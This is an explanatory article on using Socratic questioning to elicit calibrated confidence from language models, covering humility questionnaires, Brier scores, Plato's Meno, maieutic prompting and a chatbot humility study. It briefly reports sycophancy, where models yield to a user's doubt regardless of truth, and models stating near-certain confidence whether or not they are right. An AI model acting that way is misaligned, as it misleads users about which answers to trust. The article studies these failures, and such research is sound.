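# Socratic questioning as a model for eliciting calibrated uncertainty from language models

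## Humility, calibration and how a language model's confidence is measured

Socratic questioning means asking people for reasons, implications and counterexamples so that they examine their own claims, without giving them the answer. It is named after Socrates, the Athenian philosopher of the fifth century BC who is the chief speaker in most of Plato's dialogues. In the elenchus, his method of refutation, Socrates gets someone who has made a claim to agree to further statements, then shows that these conflict with the claim. The conversations often leave confident speakers less sure that they know what courage or virtue is. Teachers and psychotherapists have since adopted this kind of questioning, and psychologists have tested whether certain questions make people more aware that they may be wrong.

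Researchers and ordinary users now put the same questions to language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They hope that a question that makes a person notice their ignorance might also make a model report its own. Models write fluently whether or not the answer is right, so a user cannot tell from the prose which answers need checking. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), gives a medical example. When the evidence conflicts or a key fact about the patient is missing, the system sends the case to a clinician only if it answers "I don't know" instead of answering confidently.

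The hope that Socratic questioning can elicit calibrated uncertainty from language models rests on an analogy with people, but researchers measure humility in people and calibration in models differently. Psychologists have relied mainly on questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Researchers who study models usually compare a numerical confidence score with how often the model's answers are correct, so an improvement on one measure may not carry over to the other.

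### What a humility questionnaire measures

Intellectual humility is recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* (Alfano, Iurino and colleagues, 2017) collects definitions that differ beyond that core. The philosopher Allan Hazlett defines humility by what people believe about their own beliefs. On his account, two equally well-informed people who disagree about who will win an election can both keep their forecasts and still be humble, if each accepts that the other's forecast is reasonable. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood define humility as an unusual lack of concern for intellectual status. A person could meet their definition and still be certain of everything, so concern for status has little bearing on whether someone's confidence is accurate.

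Most psychologists measure humility by questionnaire. Knöchelmann, Kemmer and Cohrs (2026), in *Intellectual Humility*, compared four established scales in a sample of 698 people that matched the German population in age, gender and education.

| Scale | Items | A sample item | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leary Intellectual Humility Scale | 6 | "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" | Thoughts about one's own beliefs and about other people's |
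| Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale | 22 | "When someone contradicts my most important beliefs, it feels like a personal attack" (agreement lowers the score) | Separation of intellect from ego, openness to revision, respect for other views, lack of overconfidence |
| Intellectual Humility Scale, by Alfano and colleagues | 23 | "I appreciate being corrected when I make a mistake" | Open-mindedness, modesty, corrigibility, engagement with unfamiliar ideas |
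| Specific Intellectual Humility Scale | 9, or 3 in the short form | "I recognize that my views about gun control are based on limited evidence" | Views on one named topic |

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, used a version of the six-item scale to test whether a Socratic conversation with a chatbot makes people humbler. Its other items include "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be wrong" and "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their score is the mean of the six ratings. The scale measures an attitude that people ascribe to themselves. It doesn't check whether they do reconsider their opinions, or whether those opinions were right to begin with. Two people who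 both score 6 could differ widely in how often they are right and in how well they recognize when they are wrong.

Asking people to rate their own humility raises a further difficulty. Alfano and colleagues noted that anyone who claims to be humble probably is not, and they tried to word their items to avoid inviting that claim. Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, call the problem the "humility paradox". Arrogant people may sincerely believe they are open to correction, while humble people, aware of their own failings, rate themselves lower, so the highest scorers could be the least humble. The paradox is a reason to doubt self-ratings, not a measure of how often they are wrong, but it led the team to try another method. They asked people to recall three recent disagreements: one of their own choosing, one in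 which they had been wrong and one in which they had been right. For each, people reported whether they had done specific things, and how much.

The team collected answers from 633 English- and Spanish-speaking North Americans and from 2,567 adults in rural Honduras. Between 74 and 81 percent of the variance was within persons, from one disagreement to the next, leaving only about a fifth to a quarter for stable differences between people. A questionnaire about what someone is like in general averages over most of that variation. The new method still depends on what people remember and choose to report.

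Mahjabin and Baten argue that there is no good general behavioural test of humility, which would avoid relying on self-description. Someone who stays polite in a disagreement may be humble or may dislike conflict, and someone who looks up more information may be humble, curious or anxious. They defend the questionnaires by arguing that scores correlate with relevant behaviour, such as seeking information and acknowledging one's limits, and do not appear to be unduly influenced by a wish to look good.

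The comparison with language models depends on whether humility scores correlate with knowledge of one's own errors. Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024) tested this in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*. They asked 246 people to judge whether each of 60 news headlines was true (half were) and then decide whether to report or withhold each judgement. People with higher humility scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones and their own correct judgements from their mistakes, and they were not simply more cautious overall.

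Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, reached a much less flattering result with a related questionnaire on metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. It included items such as "I tend to be accurate in my self-assessments". The 179 participants had earlier judged which of two boxes held more dots and had solved a set of visual reasoning puzzles. All of them rated their confidence on the dots task, and 87 also did so on the puzzles. Those who described themselves as better at monitoring tended to do worse on many of the measures that Double computed from these ratings, because they were more confident and performed less well. The two findings are compatible because claiming to assess oneself accurately is different from admitting that one's beliefs may be wrong.

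The headline study is the more direct evidence, and it favours the humility scales. But it is a correlation across people who already differed in humility, so it does not establish that a conversation that raises someone's score also improves their sense of which answers are wrong.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Confidence can be judged on calibration and on discrimination, and the distinction matters when deciding whether lower confidence is an improvement. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. With perfect calibration, answers given at 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence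 than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Psychologists draw the same distinction under other names, and Liu and colleagues use "metacognitive sensitivity" for discrimination.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

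Here pᵢ is the probability attached to answer i, oᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and N is the number of answers. A lower score is better. The score is also proper, meaning that nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 70 percent. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Each right answer adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.7² = 0.49, so the Brier score is (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. But because the confidence is always the same, it doesn't help a user tell which 30 answers to distrust. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use the same case, which they call a constant predictor, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*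 to argue that calibration alone is too weak a standard.

Model B gives 60 of its answers 90 percent confidence, and 54 of them are right. It gives the other 40 answers 40 percent confidence, and 16 of them are right. It too is perfectly calibrated. Its squared errors total 5.4 on the high-confidence answers and 9.6 on the low-confidence ones, for a Brier score of 0.15. A user who checks only the 40 low-confidence answers will catch 24 of the 30 mistakes.

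Subtracting 20 points from Model B's confidence in every answer makes it "humbler". Its confidence drops to 70 percent in the confident group, where 90 percent of answers are right, and to 20 percent in the doubtful group, where 40 percent are right. Its Brier score worsens to 0.19.

| | Confidence | Calibrated | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% on all 100 answers | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
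| Model B | 90% on 60 answers, 40% on 40 | Yes | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Model B, 20 points lower | 70% on 60 answers, 20% on 40 | No | 0.79 | 0.19 |

Subtracting the same amount from every confidence score does not change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. Nor does lowering confidence necessarily improve calibration. If the model was calibrated to begin with, the subtraction worsens its Brier score by the square of the amount subtracted (here 0.2² = 0.04).

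Lowering confidence does help when a model is overconfident, as many language models are. If Model A had given 90 percent on every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.25, and cutting its confidence by 20 points would have lowered the score to 0.21. But anyone who knows the model's overall accuracy can make this correction by subtraction, without questioning the model, and the result still does not help the user identify which answers to doubt.

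Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Suppose Model A's 100 questions were 50 on history, of which it got 45 right, and 50 on chemistry, of which it got 25 right. Its constant 70 percent confidence would match its overall accuracy but be 20 points too low for history and 20 points too high for chemistry. Matta and colleagues take the extreme case of looking only at the answers a model gets wrong, where any confidence above zero is too high, however well calibrated the model is overall. Good calibration on a benchmark is therefore a weak guarantee for a user who asks other kinds of questions.

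### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

People can say when they feel unsure, but it is less obvious where to look for a language model's uncertainty because of how developers build it. They first train the model to give high probability to the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of writing. This pretraining goal is called the next-token objective. After "The capital of France is", training raises the probability of "Paris" because that is how the sentence usually continues. The trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it produces text by repeatedly picking one and adding it to the text so far. The objective rewards true statements only to the extent that the training text contains them or makes them likely.

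In post-training, developers train the model further on examples, human preferences or rewards, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. This stage can change how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy. It can also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or yield to the user regardless of what is true. Sycophancy complicates any experiment with follow-up questions, especially one that uses an empty challenge, a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" that expresses doubt but gives no evidence or alternative answer. If a model's stated confidence falls after such a challenge, the cause may be the user's doubt rather than the quality of the answer.

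The simplest way to get a language model's confidence is to ask for it. The confidence it states, in words or numbers, is called verbal confidence. This method works with any chatbot, but the stated confidence is also generated text, and what it measures is a separate question.

Token probability is the probability that a model's output distribution gives to a piece of text. A researcher with access to that distribution can read this probability directly instead of asking the model how confident it is. But one answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability, so a low probability may reflect unusual wording rather than a doubtful fact. In a common variant, the researcher shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true or false, and compares the probabilities of the words "true" and "false" instead of taking whichever word the model produces.

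Researchers can also measure confidence by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and grouping the answers that mean the same thing. Each group's share of the total is the confidence in that answer. If 12 out of 16 answers give the same year, the confidence in that year is 75 percent. This takes many times as much computation as a single answer.

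The choice of method can completely change how well calibrated a model appears. Matta and colleagues compared all three methods on 1,500 short factual questions, using one mid-sized reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, and the true-or-false variant of token probability. To calculate calibration error, they sorted answers into 20 confidence bands and took the root mean square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 means perfect calibration.

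| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a probability | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Token probability of "true" against "false" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement over 16 samples | 0.251 | 0.825 |

When asked for a probability, the model gave figures close to certainty whether or not its answer was right. On these questions, however, the variation among its sampled answers tracked the truth fairly well. Socratic questioning is appealing because a well-chosen question might bring the model's stated confidence closer to the confidence implied by its samples. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because earlier work had found verbal confidence to be well calibrated, and Matta and colleagues could not confirm this in their setup.

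Treating agreement between samples as confidence assumes that variation between them reflects uncertainty about the world, but a model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it 16 times out of 16. Matta and colleagues also tested whether the sampled figures behave as probabilities should, using two-step questions such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Confidence in the whole chain should never exceed confidence in the second step once the first is given, because getting the whole chain right includes getting the second step right. The model's figures broke this rule on 31 percent of the questions.

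The claim that a model became less confident is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure confidence. After a question, a model's stated confidence can fall while the spread of its sampled answers stays the same. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. Liu and colleagues report some studies that find something like self-monitoring in language models and others that conclude models are far from giving useful confidence judgements. They add that researchers disagree about what "metacognition" in a model means, and that many use the word for any prompt that makes a model review its output.

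### When a question helps

Model A gives every answer 70 percent confidence and gets 70 of 100 right. If "Are you sure?" lowers its confidence in each answer by 9 points, average confidence falls to 61 percent, the Brier score worsens from 0.21 to about 0.22, and AUROC stays at 0.5. If a request for a counterexample instead lowers its confidence by 30 points on only 30 of the answers, 20 of them wrong and 10 right, average confidence also falls to 61 percent, but the Brier score improves to 0.17 and AUROC rises to 0.76. An observer who looked only at average confidence, or at how modest the replies sounded, would rate the two questions the same.

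A question helps only if it lowers confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones. The request for a counterexample lowered confidence by an average of 20 points on wrong answers and about 4 on right ones, while "Are you sure?" lowered it by 9 on both. The same comparison can be made for people when an experimenter has recorded their confidence and knows the correct answers.

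## Exposing a contradiction: Plato's Meno and consistency checks on models

Plato's dialogue Meno, from about 385 BC, contains an early description of questioning that lower someone's confidence in wrong answers but not in right ones. Meno, a young aristocrat, tries several times to define virtue, and Socrates finds fault with each definition. Meno complains that Socrates has numbed him like a torpedo fish (an electric ray), and asks how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is. Socrates replies that learning is really recollecting what the soul already knew. To demonstrate this, he calls over a slave boy who grew up in Meno's household and has never studied geometry.

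### Doubling a square

Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long. The boy agrees that its area is four square feet and that a square twice as large would have an area of eight. Socrates asks how long the sides of the larger square would be, and the boy answers that they would clearly be double, or four feet. Socrates extends the drawing, and the boy sees that a four-foot side produces a square containing four of the original ones, with an area of sixteen. The right length must lie between two feet and four, so he tries three, but that gives an area of nine. When Socrates asks again, the boy swears by Zeus that he does not know.

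Socrates then turns to Meno. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno*, he points out that the boy at first answered boldly, as if he knew, but now neither knows nor thinks he knows. Socrates considers this an improvement, because nobody tries to learn what they think they already know. The boy will now be glad to look for the answer, when before he would have gone around telling people that doubling a square's area means doubling its side.

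The boy remains certain, however, that three times three is nine and that nine is not eight. Without that certainty, he would have had no grounds for giving up the three-foot side.

From here on, Socrates leads the boy much more firmly. He adds three equal squares to the first to make a large one of sixteen square feet, then draws a diagonal across each of the four. The diagonals enclose a tilted square made of four half-squares of two square feet each, so its area is eight square feet and its side is the diagonal of the original square (2√2, or about 2.83 feet). Socrates insists that he is only asking questions, but he drew the line that solves the problem. If Socratic questioning excludes supplying the answer, only the part of the lesson up to the boy's admission of ignorance clearly qualifies.

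Socrates credits the boy with true opinions, but not yet with knowledge. The opinions have come to him "as if in a dream", and he would have to answer the same questions many times and in many ways to know the matter properly. Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates says that someone with a true opinion about the road to Larissa, a town in Thessaly, can guide travellers as well as someone who knows the road. But true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor, which ran away unless their owner tied them down. A person ties down a true opinion, and so turns it into knowledge, by working out why it is true.

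*From ancient Greece to modern education* (Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which educated adults and adolescents answered Socrates' 50 questions. Where the slave boy had gone wrong, the vast majority made the same error, although many others were possible. Even after following every question, including the argument about the diagonal, almost half the participants could not double a square of a different size.

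In *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017) repeated the lesson at a summer science camp in Patagonia. A researcher taught 41 teenagers for 40 minutes, using 23 of the questions, and the pupils wrote down their answers. Another 40 teenagers did a quiet activity instead. All the taught pupils got the length of the side wrong the first two times. The researchers excluded nine who could not answer the last question of the lesson. Of the rest, 57 percent then doubled a new square correctly, and none of the untaught pupils did. Counting the excluded nine as failures would lower the share to roughly 40 percent. If the test had ended with the lesson, as in Plato, 78 percent would have passed.

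The pupils also tried eight further problems, of which four could be solved with the diagonal and four did not need it.

| Group | Correct on diagonal problems | Correct on other area problems |
|---|---|---|
| Taught, and doubled the new square | 62.9% | 68.9% |
| Taught, but did not double it | 16.7% | 55.7% |
| Not taught | 11.4% | 52.9% |

The pupils who failed on the new square had followed the argument minutes earlier, yet they did no better on the diagonal problems than pupils who had never heard it. This fits Socrates' warning that one round of questions is not enough, though the study did not test whether further rounds would have helped. It also did not compare the questions with a plain explanation of the diagonal, because the control group received no lesson. Success at geometry also does not show whether the pupils became better judges of what they knew.

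### What a refutation proves

Socrates describes that kind of judgement in the Apology, Plato's version of his defence speech, which Harold North Fowler translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1* (1914). The oracle at Delphi says that no one is wiser than Socrates. He is aware that he has no wisdom, so he looks for someone wiser. He finds that the politicians think they know important things but do not. He concludes that he is wiser than they are in one small respect, because he does not think he knows what he does not know.

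The craftsmen know many fine things that Socrates does not, but their skill has convinced them that they are wise about everything else too. A craftsman who accepted Socrates' lesson would stay confident about his craft and become less confident about the rest. Socratic ignorance is therefore closer to discrimination than to low confidence in general.

Socrates exposes false claims to knowledge with the elenchus. In Plato's Charmides, the title character claims that sound-mindedness is restraint (p). Socrates gets him to agree that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing (q) and that restraint is not always a fine thing (r). Since q and r imply that sound-mindedness is not restraint, both speakers conclude that p is false. But the argument shows only that Charmides cannot keep all three claims. He could have kept p and given up q or r instead.

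The classicist Gregory Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus" in 1983, and *Socratic Philosophizing* (2012), a survey of the scholarship, traces the quarter-century of argument that followed. Vlastos thought Socrates did claim to prove p false, and that two assumptions entitled him to do so. The first is that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it, and the second is that Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent. Together they imply that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true, including the premises he uses against other people.

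Richard Kraut replied that the assumptions are unnecessary, because every argument has to start from unargued premises, and Socrates may simply find his compelling. Vlastos soon conceded that he had evidence for the first assumption in only one dialogue, the Gorgias. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith objected that consistency cannot guarantee truth in any case. A man could consistently believe that Socrates is married to Xanthippe and that Socrates can fly.

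Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, argues that the elenchus can show that the answerer lacks knowledge of the subject, but not that p is false. On his reading, Socrates requires only that the answerer believe p, q and r, so he has no grounds for trusting the premises q and r more than the claim p. But someone who knew the subject would have consistent beliefs about it, so a contradiction shows that the answerer doesn't. Benson adds that the beliefs are often vague to begin with. For example, in his third attempt at a definition, Charmides repeats something he has heard and may not understand.

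The dispute has a direct counterpart in probabilities. If p, q and r cannot all be true, at most two of them are, so coherent probabilities for the three must add up to no more than 2. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each has a total of 2.7 and is therefore overconfident by at least 23 points on average. An observer can work this out without knowing which one is false.

The contradiction alone does not show which belief to give up. If the answerer is 99 percent sure of each of the premises q and r, the claim p can be at most 2 percent likely, and the refutation works as Vlastos and Kraut thought it did. The slave is in this position because his premises are simple arithmetic. If all three beliefs seem equally likely, as on Benson's reading, the answerer might lower each to two-thirds. That would reduce the overconfidence but would not help the answerer tell which belief is false. An elenchus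 improves discrimination only if the answerer has some reason to trust the premises more than the claim, or the claim more than the premises.

### What the method needs from the answerer

For a contradiction to change what someone thinks, and not merely what they say next, four conditions have to hold.

1. The answerer says what they believe. Socrates warns his friend Crito not to agree to anything contrary to his real opinion.
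2. The answerer holds the beliefs together. If p has already gone by the time q arrives, there is nothing to reconcile.
3. The answerer feels the conflict as a reason to revise.
4. The revision lasts.

Socrates seems to drop the sincerity requirement once, in the Republic. Thrasymachus asks what difference it makes whether he believes his claim that injustice is a virtue, and Socrates answers that it makes none. Benson points out that this claim is the target of the argument, not one of its premises. He thinks Socrates requires the answerer to believe the premises and also to recognise those beliefs as their own.

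Plato's characters most often fail on the third condition, though Socrates himself meets it. *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation* points to a passage in the Gorgias where he calls being refuted a greater good than refuting someone else, because it rids him of a false belief. Few of his partners agree. Benson counts 21 people whose claims to wisdom Socrates examines in these dialogues. Seven at most admit their ignorance, and only Meno and the slave continue the inquiry afterwards. Others change their definition, drop out or, like Euthyphro, leave annoyed. In the Apology, Socrates complains that the people his young imitators examine get angry with him instead of with themselves.

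The statues of Daedalus illustrate the fourth condition, and Goldin's pupils show how quickly it can fail. Separate experiments address whether a language model has beliefs at all and whether its revisions last, but the four conditions already help show what an automated elenchus contains and leaves out.

### Letting a solver settle the contradiction

In a study published in September 2025, mathematics education researchers Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides put the Meno problem to ChatGPT-4, by then an old model. The Jerusalem Post reported that they first imitated Socrates' questions, then introduced deliberate errors and new variants. According to the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, the chatbot appeared to improvise and made mistakes like a student's. Live Science's *Scientists asked ChatGPT to solve a math problem* describes one of them. Asked to double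 a rectangle, ChatGPT replied that geometry offered no solution because the rectangle's diagonal would not work. But the diagonals of squares drawn on the old sides can serve as the sides of the new rectangle. The exchange reproduces the slave's confident error, but it relied on two experts who knew the answer.

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), named after Socrates' comparison of himself to a midwife, automated the search for contradictions using GPT-3, a model now several generations out of date. GPT-3 would answer "true" to both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero". Exactly one of these is right, so a model that is 90 percent confident in both is overconfident by an average of 40 points.

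The method decides whether a statement is true in five steps:

1. GPT-3 writes explanations for both answers, by completing "True, because" and "False, because".
2. For each explanation, the program asks GPT-3 whether it is true and whether its negation is true. An explanation passes if the two replies are opposite.
3. If an explanation fails, GPT-3 writes further explanations for and against it. The program goes two levels deep and discards branches that never reach a statement that passes.
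4. A second, much smaller model labels pairs of statements where one supports or contradicts the other.
5. A solver, an ordinary piece of logic software, looks for the assignment of "true" and "false" to all the statements that satisfies the most constraints, counted by weight.

The weight of an explanation E measures how strongly GPT-3 favours it over its negation:

weight of E = [P("true" | E) − P("true" | not E)] / [P("true" | E) + P("true" | not E)]

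One of the paper's test statements is that war cannot have a tie. GPT-3 wrote in its favour that war always has a victor and a loser. Suppose it also wrote, against the statement, that some wars end without a winner. Suppose it gives "true" a probability of 0.65 for the first explanation and 0.35 for its negation, and 0.9 for the second explanation and 0.1 for its negation. The explanations' weights are then 0.3 and 0.8. Three links each have a weight of 1: the first explanation supports the statement, the second contradicts it, and the two explanations contradict each other.

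| "Always a victor and a loser" | "Some wars end without a winner" | "War cannot have a tie" | Total weight satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 2.1 |
| True | True | False | 2.1 |
| True | False | True | 3.3 |
| False | True | False | 3.8 |

The four remaining combinations score 3.0 or less, so the solver rejects the statement that war cannot have a tie. GPT-3 had answered "true" to both explanations, a position that corresponds to the first two rows, which score lowest. It did not detect the conflict or revise either answer. The solver dropped the explanation with the smaller weight, and would have reached the opposite verdict if the weights had been swapped. The solver does not send its result back to GPT-3, which would still answer "true" if asked again about victors and losers.

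The solver, which is separate from the language model, meets the second and third conditions by processing the statements together and resolving the conflict. It does this by rejecting the less credible statements, which is consistent with Vlastos and Kraut's view. This works to the extent that GPT-3's probabilities are accurate.

On one set of commonsense statements, the method raised GPT-3's accuracy from 58.1 percent with ordinary prompting to 72.5 percent. Taking a majority vote over many sampled answers reached only 61.4 percent. When Jung and colleagues replaced the smaller model's labels with links computed from GPT-3's own probabilities, accuracy fell to 65.6 percent, so about half of the gain depended on using a second model to label GPT-3's statements. Consistency did not guarantee truth here either. Experts examined 50 questions that the method got wrong and found that all the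 accepted explanations were factual in only 42 percent of them. The experiments measured accuracy and not calibration, so they do not show that the method gives users trustworthy confidence figures.

### Self-contradiction in newer work

More recent methods can find contradictions without building a tree of explanations. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) is close to the elenchus because it takes its premises from what the model has already said. It extracts simple facts from a multiple-choice question and the model's answer and explanation, then writes yes-or-no questions, each with the reply that the explanation implies. If a model explains that whales surface because they breathe with lungs, a follow-up might ask whether whales have lungs. A checker then flags any reply that differs from the expected one. A mismatch shows that the explanation and the reply conflict, but, as with Charmides, it does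 not show which to reject.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as prone to contradicting themselves across different questions. The probabilities models give can also contradict each other, as did the impossible confidence figures that Matta and colleagues found on 31 percent of their two-step questions.

Some failures produce no contradiction. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions, in which the model secretly chooses a target and answers yes or no while the user guesses. The model might say that the target can fly and later that it cannot, which any observer can catch. But the target can also drift without a contradiction. Suppose the model starts with a tiger and truthfully answers that it is an animal, is large and eats meat. If the most probable target has become a lion by the fourth question, every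 answer so far is still correct. The researchers look for such drift by measuring, turn by turn, how likely the model finds each candidate. An elenchus would miss this failure of the second condition, and a questioner could easily mistake it for success, because the answers agree with one another even though the model has not kept to one target.

In *Elenchus* (2026), the language model plays Socrates and a human expert reconciles the contradictions. The model records what the expert has asserted and denied and proposes that certain commitments conflict, and the expert accepts or contests each proposal. The model can be wrong about a conflict without doing much harm, because the system adds nothing to its record of what follows from what until the expert has ruled on it.

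Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers specify and evaluate a model's answers one at a time, although many failures, including confident errors, are hard to detect without comparing answers to different questions. They propose training models directly for consistency, including consistency between what a model does and how it describes its own behaviour. Such training might lead a model to give confidence figures that obey the rules of probability. But a model that repeated the same misconception in every context would also be consistent, so developers would still have to check its answers against the facts.

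## A twelve-minute Socratic dialogue that raised people's humility scores

Socrates annoyed many of the people he refuted. In March 2026, Mahjabin and Baten reported an experiment testing whether a friendlier questioner, a chatbot, could make people humbler. They recruited 400 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned half to a Socratic conversation with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The other half spent the same time chatting with the model about American health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

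The Socratic conversation had three stages of four minutes each, based on Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that orders learning tasks from remembering an idea to creating something with it. People first recalled what intellectual humility is and explained it in their own words. They then applied it to scenarios and analysed their own responses. Finally, they came up with and justified cases where humility helps or a lack of it causes problems. At each turn, the chatbot was to comment briefly on the person's last answer and ask exactly one open-ended question, in about 20 to 40 words.

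Everyone filled in the six-item humility scale before the conversation and right after it. A third round followed 14 days later, and 346 people completed all three. The averages below come from Mahjabin and Baten's statistical model.

| Group | Before | Straight after | 14 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic conversation | 5.88 | 6.14 | 6.02 |
| Control conversation | 5.90 | 5.98 | 5.86 |

The Socratic group gained 0.187 points more than the control group on the 7-point scale. The score is the mean of six ratings, so this is about one extra step on one item, such as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". Mahjabin and Baten call the effect moderate, with a Hedges' g of 0.46. Hedges' g is a difference divided by a standard deviation, and 0.46 is consistent with using the standard deviation of people's changes, about 0.4 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of their scores before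 the conversation, 0.76 points, gives only about 0.25.

Some people changed much more than others. Scores rose by at least 0.78 points or so, enough to be unlikely from measurement error alone, for 14.5 percent of the Socratic group and 4.5 percent of the control group. Anyone who started above about 6.2 could not rise that much, and the average starting score was 5.9, so the results may understate the effect.

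After 14 days, the Socratic group's advantage over the control group was still 0.187 points, which is what Mahjabin and Baten mean by no detectable decay. The Socratic group's gain had fallen from 0.26 points to 0.14, but the control group's scores had fallen just as much. Perhaps answering the same questions twice in one sitting had briefly raised everyone's ratings.

### What the higher scores could mean

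The chatbot taught people three facets of humility: awareness of the limits of their knowledge, openness to opposing viewpoints, and willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong. The questionnaire covers the same three facets, with items such as "I recognize the value in opinions that are different from my own". People who have just spent twelve minutes explaining why this is a good attitude can tell which answer the researchers hope for, which may explain their higher scores. The comparison group, who argued about cats, had no such hint. The two-week delay weakens this explanation only a little, because people may remember the lesson.

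Another item is "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence". Nobody could acquire that habit in twelve minutes, so the immediate rise must come from a change in how people described themselves or what they intended to do. In line with the humility paradox, a man who realises during the conversation that he hasn't changed his mind about anything in years ought to rate himself lower on this item.

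Mahjabin and Baten doubt that any single task could measure humility. They also defend self-report by arguing that people should be less tempted to flatter themselves when the questions don't directly mention humility. That is less reassuring when people answer the questionnaire after a lesson in the attitudes it lists. Mahjabin and Baten claim only to have shifted humility "as captured by validated psychometric instruments".

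The experiment also cannot show that Socratic questions produced the gain. The treatment combined them with a staged lesson about humility, and the control conversation had neither. Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge this and recommend testing the components separately. One comparison group could read about the three facets without answering any questions. Another could answer Socratic questions about their own views on a topic such as rent control, without any mention of humility. The second would be closer to what Socrates did, which was to make people defend a claim against their own admissions. Mahjabin and Baten's conversation did not require this, and it took the value of humility as its premise.

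The experiment also did not test calibration, because participants did not answer factual questions or say how confident they were. In *The Psychology of Intellectual Humility*, Leary (2018) distinguishes humility from a mere lack of confidence because humble people also pay attention to the limits of their evidence. Someone who simply became less sure of everything could agree more strongly that their beliefs may be wrong.

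### Courses, debates and therapy

Mahjabin and Baten contrast their result with those of longer programmes that had little effect. A five-week philosophy course introduced students to intellectual humility but did not reliably raise it, and a week-long philosophy summer camp for teenagers and younger children produced no measurable gain. The course's result is some evidence against the suspicion that teaching people about humility is enough to make them give humbler answers.

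Other programmes have had more success, and *The development of an online intellectual humility intervention* (Lee, Wong and Krumrei-Mancuso, 2025) cites two. In one, participants became humbler about political disagreements as they worked through eight online lessons of 30 to 60 minutes. The other gave adults weekly exercises for three months and raised both their momentary and their general humility. Mahjabin and Baten's conversation is therefore unusual mainly because it is so short.

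Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, observed people's behaviour instead of relying on a questionnaire. Their 303 participants, mostly students, debated English university tuition fees in small groups. Beforehand, some wrote about the value most important to them, an exercise called self-affirmation, while others wrote about drinks they liked or disliked. Linguists who did not know who had done which exercise then coded the recordings. The humility score had three parts:

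humility = qualified engagement − boosted conviction − servility

Qualified engagement covers replies such as "okay but", which take up what someone else has said. Boosted conviction covers words such as "obviously". Servility is the number of bare affirmations, such as "yeah", divided by one plus the number of other coded responses. A speaker with 6 qualified replies, 4 boosted statements and 12 bare affirmations would score 6 − 4 − 12/11, or about 0.9. Because servility is subtracted, someone who agrees with everything does not count as humble.

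Self-affirmation raised the score by 0.27 standard deviations. About 61 percent of the people who had written about their values scored above the control group's average, compared with the 50 percent expected if the exercise had no effect. The exercise changed how people debated, but they were no better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Both groups rated the strong arguments only slightly more persuasive.

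The participants had also filled in the 22-item humility scale, but scores on its four subscales were essentially unrelated to the coded behaviour, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.05. Hanel and colleagues suggest that people may not have had formal debates in mind when they described themselves, and that a questionnaire might better predict behaviour averaged over many situations. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that Mahjabin and Baten's participants would argue more humbly. Prike and colleagues, by contrast, found that higher humility scores were associated with better judgement of news headlines.

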